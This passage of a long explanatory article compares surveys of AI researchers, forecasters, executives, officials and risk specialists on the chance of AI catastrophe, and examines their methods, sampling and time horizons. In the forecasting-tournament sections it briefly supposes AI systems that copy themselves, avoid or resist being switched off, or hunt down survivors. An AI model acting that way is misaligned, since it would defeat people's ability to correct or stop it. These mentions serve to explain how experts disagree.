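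|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1% | Hype, bias, privacy and other present problems |
| 25 | 5% | Jobs, misuse and other present problems |
| 25 | 10% | Misinformation, misuse and inequality |
| 16 | 40% | Malicious use (11), misinformation (5) |
| 10 | 80% | Existential risk (3), alignment and control (4), advanced AI (2), disempowerment (1) |

AI Impacts would find a median of 10% and a mean of 18.4%, with 51 of the 100 researchers giving at least a 10% chance and 26 giving at least 25%. These figures are close to the real results from December 2024. UCL would report that only 3% named existential risk, as it did in 2024. No researcher would have changed her mind or contradicted herself between the surveys.

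The 25 researchers who give a 10% chance are easy to understand, because they are like the hypothetical hospital consultant who put extinction at 5% but worried most about disinformation.

The 16 who think there is a 40% chance of disaster but name a different worry are harder to explain. The 11 of them who name malicious use may be naming what they think would cause the disaster. The others may have taken "worries you" to mean what bothers them day to day, or they may have written 40% without much thought. If these explanations seem unconvincing, AI Impacts may have attracted too many alarmed researchers, or UCL too few.

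The exact numbers in the example are invented, but some of the pattern must hold if both surveys are accurate for the same group of researchers. Since 51% give at least a 10% chance and at most 10.4% name any of the four related worries, at least 40 in every 100 researchers must give a chance that high without naming any of those worries.

Like UCL's respondents, AI Impacts' respondents put misinformation well ahead of an AI catastrophe, even though half of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In December 2024 the figure was 83%, according to Portfolio, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe.

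This is evidence that most of the difference comes from the questions rather than the people surveyed. Asking only about people's greatest worry also leaves out their other serious concerns. In the AI Impacts survey, 43% of respondents said a catastrophe caused by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than twelve times the share of UCL's respondents who named existential risk first.

Their views on alignment are similar. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may differ from what they want. Of those who read it, 54% said the problem was very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

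Researchers in the two surveys also had similar views of AI's benefits. In UCL's survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% said the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

### What each design can miss

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could give a probability but not explain what it referred to. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of that probability was for extinction rather than permanent disempowerment, and she suspects the share for extinction was low. It is therefore wrong to report that researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, though it would be fair to describe the 10% as existential risk.

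The survey also misses some kinds of researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out to Scientific American that AI Impacts didn't invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences. Those researchers might be more concerned about present harms. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

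Interviews with people from those companies can't fill the gap. SMARTmania describes a series by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

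Grace also checked which groups replied less often. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. These biases would shift the results in different directions, and Grace thinks they are small.

UCL's question didn't prompt researchers to think about extinction, so it is the better one for finding out what they already worry about. But it records only what each person chose to write first.

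The low response rate is another weakness. UCL sent two reminders but offered no payment, and 96% of the people invited are missing from the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that those who replied are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, so the 3.4% figure for existential risk could be too high or too low. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher for existential risk to be the most common worry.

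Each team has criticised the other, with some exaggeration. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts' approach sheds "very little light" on the diversity of opinion and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Yet AI Impacts published the full spread of its respondents' probabilities, and the eleven scenarios include bias, inequality and misinformation. Before the 2026 paper came out, Grace complained that UCL had not been transparent about whom it surveyed. The paper explains how the team chose the authors it surveyed, but her criticism of the response rate is still valid, and the paper reports no check on whether the people who didn't reply differed from those who did.

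A survey could avoid much of this dispute by asking the same people about both probability and concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts about both in late 2025, covering 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The experts judged that, if AI developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction, with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm included both dangerous capabilities and false information, so they did not treat advanced AI and present harms as rival concerns.

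## Forecasters and specialists in other catastrophic risks

Most surveys record people's views before they have debated them with others. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, had 169 forecasters and experts on catastrophic risks debate for months. They still disagreed about AI at the end. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, was 0.38%.

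### How the tournament worked

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, swaps these two numbers, which must be a mistake because her table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

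There were 59 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made their forecasts alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups to debate. Later it merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and they debated again before submitting new forecasts. Participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations.

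Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. A participant who put the chance of extinction at 10% but expected the median superforecaster to say 0.5% could enter both numbers without hiding her own opinion. The drawback is that this method rewards knowledge of other people's views, so if everyone in the tournament made the same mistake about AI, whoever predicted that mistake most accurately would score highest.

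The experts were not typical of their fields. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also cite its dropout rates, which were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to worry about AI, so a different set of experts might have given lower probabilities. Dropout could also have raised the experts' probabilities, since people who find extinction far-fetched have less reason to spend months discussing it.

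It is also unclear how much the AI specialists knew about building AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's essay on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, quotes his account. McCluskey encountered only a small fraction of the participants, but his remark is a reason not to treat these specialists as equivalent to the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

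### The probabilities each group gave

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. It defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median probability that AI would cause each by a given year.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
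| Catastrophe, AI specialists (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI specialists (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These rows include only about 30 of the 80 experts, so the 3% does not represent the views of the specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change. For all dangers combined, FRI's median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

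The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100, while the gap grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. The falling ratio suggests that the groups disagreed partly about when AI would become dangerous, which FRI investigated in a later study.

The 5% median that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023 isn't directly comparable with the 3% here. AI Impacts' questions covered a world in which AI systems take permanent control but most people survive, which neither definition here includes.

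The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Their answer to the Royal Free's question about AI and nuclear weapons could therefore have depended on whether they considered catastrophe or extinction.

Killing nearly everyone is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity. Some teams in the tournament pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants may nevertheless have rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because, unlike a bomb or a virus, it could deliberately hunt for survivors.

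Even the superforecasters thought AI risk was worth working to reduce. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. After the tournament, FRI asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that was doing nothing yet about catastrophic risks, and the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded, even if it should get less money overall than nuclear risk.

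### Why few people changed their minds

According to FRI's announcement, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money on offer for persuading others.

The format probably didn't help. FRI asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and look at more if possible. McCluskey would have preferred to discuss a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants, commenting on the announcement, complained about debating in written threads. One recalled that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details.

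But the format probably wasn't the only reason for the disagreement. People who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons, which a dispute only about AI would not obviously explain. Participants may have already differed in how fragile they thought the world was, and a few comments about AI were unlikely to change that.

Doubt about whether AGI will arrive doesn't explain most of the gap either. In a survey after the tournament, FRI told participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Even under this shared assumption, the median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI specialists.

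Hadshar also concludes that the superforecasters who took this survey more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction when they assumed AGI, from an earlier median of 0.225%. This conclusion is less secure because the later question, as she quotes it, asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. The median superforecaster in the tournament had already given a 1% chance of extinction from all causes, without assuming anything about AGI. Respondents may have understood from the context that the later question was about AI. If they didn't, assuming AGI may have made little difference to their estimates.

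### A closer study of sceptics and concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) followed up the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

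The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so their estimates don't represent experts or forecasters in general. The study is better evidence about why they disagreed. Over eight weeks, they read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. According to FRI's full report, the median time spent was 80 hours for sceptics, who had more to learn about AI, and 31 hours for concerned participants. Both groups spent far longer on the subject than someone who fills in a 15-minute questionnaire.

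At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, these figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Many participants did not attribute their change of mind to the other side's arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement.

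FRI also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change what people believe. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if testers found these abilities, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without them. But FRI calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 1 point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups.

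#### Different expectations about the long run

The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century. When FRI asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within a thousand years, the median answer was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. 80,000 Hours highlights this result in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), and it is surprising if one assumes the sceptics consider AI harmless.

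The 30% includes bad outcomes that are far less severe than extinction, so the groups agreed partly because the question was broader. Timing also mattered. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important intellectual work. But when FRI asked for the date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

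The sceptics expected a long delay between AI being able to do most intellectual work and AI deciding what happens in the world. Some argued that physical abilities would also matter and that many tasks would still need people. The sceptics and their opponents might therefore give the same answer to a survey question that gives no date and asks only whether AI "could" threaten humanity.

#### Different standards of proof

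The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the standard argument for existential risk. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future, and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously.

The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to end suddenly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents, and expected people to fare badly once something more intelligent than them existed. Each comparison favours the conclusion of the group that chose it. The sceptics could point out that most technologies have not ended the world, though most of them were not more intelligent than the people who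 invented them.

This helps explain why 80 hours of discussion had so little effect. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned participant read the same argument that advanced AI would resist being switched off. The concerned participant sees another reason to worry. The sceptic can't find a mistake in it, but she has seen plenty of convincing arguments about the future turn out to be wrong, so her estimate hardly changes. More arguments of the same kind won't bring their estimates closer together.

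### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions were known, counting each date or threshold as a separate question. FRI reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The first three rows are standard tests of AI systems, and the last is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

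| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster can give an event a 10% chance, see it happen and still have been reasonable, because one in ten such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse. The four outcomes weren't independent, since the same advances in language models led to all of them. But the chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'. If the outcomes had been independent,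 the chance would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

The experts did better on these questions, but not necessarily because they understood AI better. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

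The AI and climate specialists were different people, so this does not prove a shared bias. But experts may generally expect their own field to advance quickly, and so would look perceptive whenever it did. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

Another tournament question was whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question is a more demanding test of AI than the benchmarks, because an AI can score highly in mathematics without matching people at most other intellectual work.

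### Whether short-range skill carries over to 2100

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within about two years, mostly about politics and economics. Such questions give forecasters frequent feedback and often have past cases to count. A forecaster who is asked whether the World Health Organization will declare an emergency next year can check how often it has done so before, but there are no past cases of people building a superintelligence.

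Tournament participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measured how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower probabilities of extinction. The median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists. This is a weaker reason to trust the less worried participants than it first seems. The specialists' figure comes from only five people, and superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who had often discussed forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

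FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate. So FRI's data don't support dismissing the AI specialists because superforecasters have better records, or the superforecasters because they misjudged the mathematics olympiad.

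The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change tends to score well on such questions, but it is useless for judging the risk of extinction, because it would always put the chance at zero and would be correct every year until extinction happened.

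Underestimating AI's abilities is also a different mistake from underestimating the danger. A superforecaster who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 0.475% chance if it did, would put the risk at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. If rapid progress convinced her that AGI was certain, her estimate would rise to 0.475%, still less than a sixth of the AI specialists' 3%. To reach 3%, she would have to think AGI more likely to cause extinction if it arrived, and an AI winning an olympiad medal is little evidence of that.

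She might have other reasons to raise her estimate. If AGI arrives decades earlier than she expected, people will have less time to learn how to control it. And since she was wrong about how fast AI would improve, she should perhaps be less confident about how it will behave. In practice, surprising progress seems to have had little effect on forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and most kept their original estimates.

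Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the dispute about extinction, because both groups consider survival very likely. The superforecasters' median probability of survival was 99.62%, and the AI specialists' was 97%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then be only 50.7% confident that the superforecasters' figure was the better one.

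## Executives, public officials and risk specialists

Participants in the forecasting tournament had to think as far ahead as 2100. Most surveys of executives, public officials and risk specialists cover the next two to 25 years, and the period chosen affects how worried respondents seem.

### The Yale poll of chief executives

In June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, news outlets reported that 42% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The figure came from a poll at the Yale CEO Summit, an invitation-only online event run by the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld. About 200 CEOs attended, according to Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), and 119 answered the poll, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola.

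Yale gave the results to CNN, and East Idaho News carried CNN's story under the title *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity in 5 to 10 years*. The head counts in this table are calculated from the percentages.

| Answer, as CNN reported it | Share | CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity in five years | 8% | 10 |
| AI could potentially destroy humanity in ten years | 34% | 40 |
| That could never happen, and they are "not worried" | 58% | 69 |

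CNN and Fortune (2023) both paraphrased the question, so its exact wording is unclear. According to both, CEOs were asked whether AI "has the potential" to destroy humanity. A CEO who put the chance at 1% could say yes, so the 42% doesn't show that anyone thought the disaster was likely.

The reported answers leave out everything after 2033. A CEO who feared a catastrophe in 2050 could choose "ten years" or "never", but neither matched that view. The third answer also combines a forecast with a feeling.

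Asked whether the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated, 42% of the CEOs said yes and 58% said no. The share who said yes was unexpectedly low, since 58% had said that AI could never destroy humanity. If everybody answered both questions, at least 16% of the CEOs (about 19 people) said "never" but did not consider the catastrophe overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, such as mass unemployment, or they may have chosen "never" because they expected the danger to come after ten years.

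About 60% of those at the summit took part in the survey, a much higher rate than in most surveys of doctors or AI researchers. But the guests were invited by Sonnenfeld's institute and chose to attend, so the result can't be extended to executives in general. Few of them ran companies that build advanced AI, and running a large retailer doesn't particularly prepare someone to judge whether people could control a superintelligence.

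Sonnenfeld told CNN that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". A week later, he and Tian complained in Fortune about "paralyzing societal alarmism" over AI. According to CNN, 87% of the CEOs said AI's potential opportunity was not overstated, and 48% picked healthcare as the industry it would transform most.

### What worried executives in 2026

No executive poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the question about humanity. The closest poll is a quarterly survey by two American business groups, the Conference Board and the Business Council. They surveyed 142 CEOs between 3 and 16 February 2026, according to Albany CEO's *CEO Confidence Rose Significantly in Q1* (2026). Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reports that AI or new technology was a top concern for 60%. It topped the list for the first time since the Conference Board began asking about AI in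 2024.

Fear of AI among executives did not necessarily grow from 42% to 60%, because CIO Dive describes the 2026 question as being about potential harm to the CEOs' own industries. A software CEO might name AI because her customers can now write their own programs, even if she doesn't think it endangers anyone's life. In the same survey, the share of CEOs who planned to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35%, and confidence reached its highest level in a year. CEOs who respond to AI by investing more are probably thinking about competition.

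AI rose from third place in the previous quarter to first, but its share rose only from 53% to 60%. For a random sample of 142, the margin of error on the 60% figure alone would be about 8 points.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Public officials have answered broader questions over a longer period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. The first had 524 respondents in spring 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second had 504 in May and June 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew random samples from a national list. This makes the study sounder than a poll of conference guests, although officials could still choose not to respond.

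The officials said whether AI would increase or decrease various things between 2025 and 2050. These were the harms that most of them expected, with both years combined:

| Expected effect of AI, 2025 to 2050 | Share |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Weaker data security | 64% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| Higher probability of great power war | 56% |
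| Weaker US democracy | 53% |

The effects that Hatz and colleagues report do not include human extinction or loss of control of AI. The closest is war between great powers, which could become nuclear. But officials gave only the direction in which AI would change the chance of such a war, not the size of the change. An official who thought AI would raise the chance from 10% to 11% could have given the same answer as one who thought it would rise to 50%. Also, governments would start such a war, so the 56% figure isn't evidence that officials feared an AI that nobody could switch off.

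Many officials had no firm view. When asked about great power war, 24% answered "I don't know", and 54% of all the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. More educated officials were slightly less likely to expect AI to make great power war more probable.

Between 2022 and 2023, expectations of harm did not change significantly on any item, but support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

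This combination is puzzling because people usually want more regulation when they expect more harm. The surveys may have been too small to detect a modest increase in concern. To keep the questionnaire short, Hatz and colleagues showed each official only some of the items, so fewer than 400 people a year answered the question about war. Officials may also have come to expect the same harms sooner. Suppose that in 2022 an official expected AI to flood her town with false information by 2045, and that after trying ChatGPT she expected it by 2025. She would have a new reason to want regulation, but her answer about the period from 2025 to 2050 would stay the same.

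Evidence about national politicians is thinner. YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs in 2023, according to Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI*. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% of them felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Neither figure is much evidence of their views on catastrophic risk. Schiff, at Purdue University, has analysed survey data from 129 American state legislators, but his subject is how AI becomes a partisan issue.

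### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum (2026), which brings together leaders from business, government and academia, surveyed more than 1,300 experts for its latest annual report on global risks. The experts considered 33 risks, including war, inflation, pollution and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", over three periods.

| Period | Rank of adverse AI outcomes | How respondents answered |
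|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8th | Chose one top risk |
| Two years, to 2028 | 30th | Judged how severe each risk would be |
| Ten years, to 2036 | 5th | Judged how severe each risk would be |

The rank for 2026 comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), and the other two from Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026).

The apparent dip in concern about AI after 2026, before a sharp rise, probably comes from the change of method. Only 4% of respondents chose AI as the top risk for 2026, but this put it eighth because each respondent had one choice and many risks received almost no votes. When respondents judged every risk separately, those 4% had little influence on AI's overall score.

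The two-year and ten-year ranks are easier to compare because both are based on severity. AI's jump from 30th to 5th is the largest of any risk, according to the World Economic Forum. But ranks don't show how much severity increased. If 25 risks had nearly identical scores, a tiny rise in AI's score could move it past all of them.

The category of adverse outcomes of AI is also very broad, including unemployment, a fatal error by a hospital's software and human extinction. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) mentions labour markets, the reliability of information and autonomous weapons in its discussion of technological change. A respondent who put AI among the worst risks of the next decade could have been thinking of any of these.

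The Forum lists some of the best-known dangers of AI as separate categories. Misinformation and disinformation came second over two years and fourth over ten, and cyber insecurity came sixth and eighth. A respondent who feared fake videos at the next election would probably count them as disinformation. That may have left "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" for harms people expect later, such as mass unemployment or systems nobody can control. Part of the jump could therefore come from how the Forum divides up the risks.

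According to the World Economic Forum, the three risks that ranked above both misinformation and AI over ten years were all environmental ones, namely extreme weather, loss of biodiversity and critical changes to the Earth's systems. In the 2022 edition, the category closest to AI, adverse technological advances, ranked eighth over ten years. AI's fifth place suggests that concern has grown, but the 2022 category also included other technologies.

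### The Delphi study of AI risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. They knew much more about AI's dangers than most executives or officials. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

The Delphi study had three rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October, they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. They repeated the process in November. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%).

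For example, an expert might at first rate a risk as very severe because she has misread its definition, then lower her rating when her colleagues' comments reveal the mistake. Because the comments are anonymous, she can't defer to the most famous person on the panel. The method is less useful against a mistake that everyone shares, since the feedback will only reassure the panel.

#### Severity and likelihood

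The experts judged severity and likelihood together. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For example, an expert on misalignment who gave these levels 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 points would be estimating a 10% chance of catastrophe. Her average severity rating would be 2.5, counting negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5.

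Each expert did this twice, first for a scenario in which organisations and governments carried on as usual, and then for one in which they made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
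| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying that could cause harm through a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident.

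Misalignment was also a separate category. It wasn't in the top five for average severity, but the experts gave it a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe if practical measures were taken. That was 8 points lower than their business-as-usual estimate, which was therefore about 17%.

The 17% figure includes outcomes far less severe than AI escaping human control and killing everyone by 2030. A misaligned trading system that crashed a stock market could cross the study's $100 billion threshold without injuring anybody. The researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks may already cost more than $10 billion each year. A global collapse of democracy or more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) would also count as a catastrophe.

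The percentages are also means, which a few very worried experts can raise, as in the AI Impacts surveys. Experts in the study disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so many may have given much lower figures than those in the table.

The probabilities of these risks also shouldn't be added together, because the risks overlap and aren't independent. An attack with a virus that AI helped to design, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't apply here. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe.

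#### The experts' top concerns

In a separate question, every expert chose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) each had 21.6%.

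The 26.8% is the share of experts who put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three, while the 21.0% in the table is the average probability that the same risk will cause a catastrophe.

Just over a quarter of the experts put the leading concern in their top three, only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if they had chosen three of the 24 risks at random. That concern covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so its lead is little evidence of how much the experts fear AI escaping control. Malicious use was also the most common answer in the UCL survey of AI researchers.

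Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only 20th in their severity ratings. Doctors who fear losing their skills would probably share that concern. The experts also rated healthcare as highly vulnerable to overreliance, loss of privacy and discrimination.

#### Who joined the panel

Worried experts were probably overrepresented in the survey. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed it. The other respondents seem to have come through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk probably already think the subject is important.

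Asking experts to rate only risks in their own fields may have pushed the estimates up further. Someone who studies cyberattacks knows more about them than most people, but may have chosen the field because they found it alarming. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so some averages are based on few people's answers.

### How the period changes the answer

The four surveys cover different time horizons, which alone could make people with the same long-term fears seem to disagree. For example, two executives might both think there is a 48% chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100. The first thinks there is no risk until the end of 2035 and a 1% risk each year after that. The second thinks the risk is about 0.87% every year from the start of 2026. The chance of extinction within n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n, where r is the annual risk.

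| By the end of | Survey with roughly this limit | First executive | Second executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Delphi study | 0% | 4% |
| 2033 | Yale poll | 0% | 7% |
| 2036 | World Economic Forum | 1% | 9% |
| 2050 | Local officials | 14% | 20% |
| 2100 | None of the four | 48% | 48% |

In the Yale poll, the first executive would probably have chosen "never" and joined the 58% who were reportedly "not worried". In a survey that asked about the period up to 2100, she would have been among the most alarmed respondents. Asking only about a short period therefore doesn't separate people who think AI is safe from people who think the danger will come later.

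In the Yale survey, 8% of CEOs thought AI could destroy humanity within five years, and another 34% chose ten years, bringing the total to 42%. Some may have chosen ten years because it was the latest date available, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of when they expected the danger.

The World Economic Forum survey provides better evidence because the same respondents judged the same list of risks for two future periods, so AI's rise from 30th to 5th can't come from surveying different people. The rise shows that AI seemed more severe relative to other risks when respondents looked further ahead, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

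Local officials were considering a period of 25 years, in which technology and politics could change greatly. That may have made harmful effects easier to expect, but it also made them harder to judge. Hatz and colleagues note that most policymakers have no training in forecasting, which they suggest is one reason for the many "I don't know" answers.

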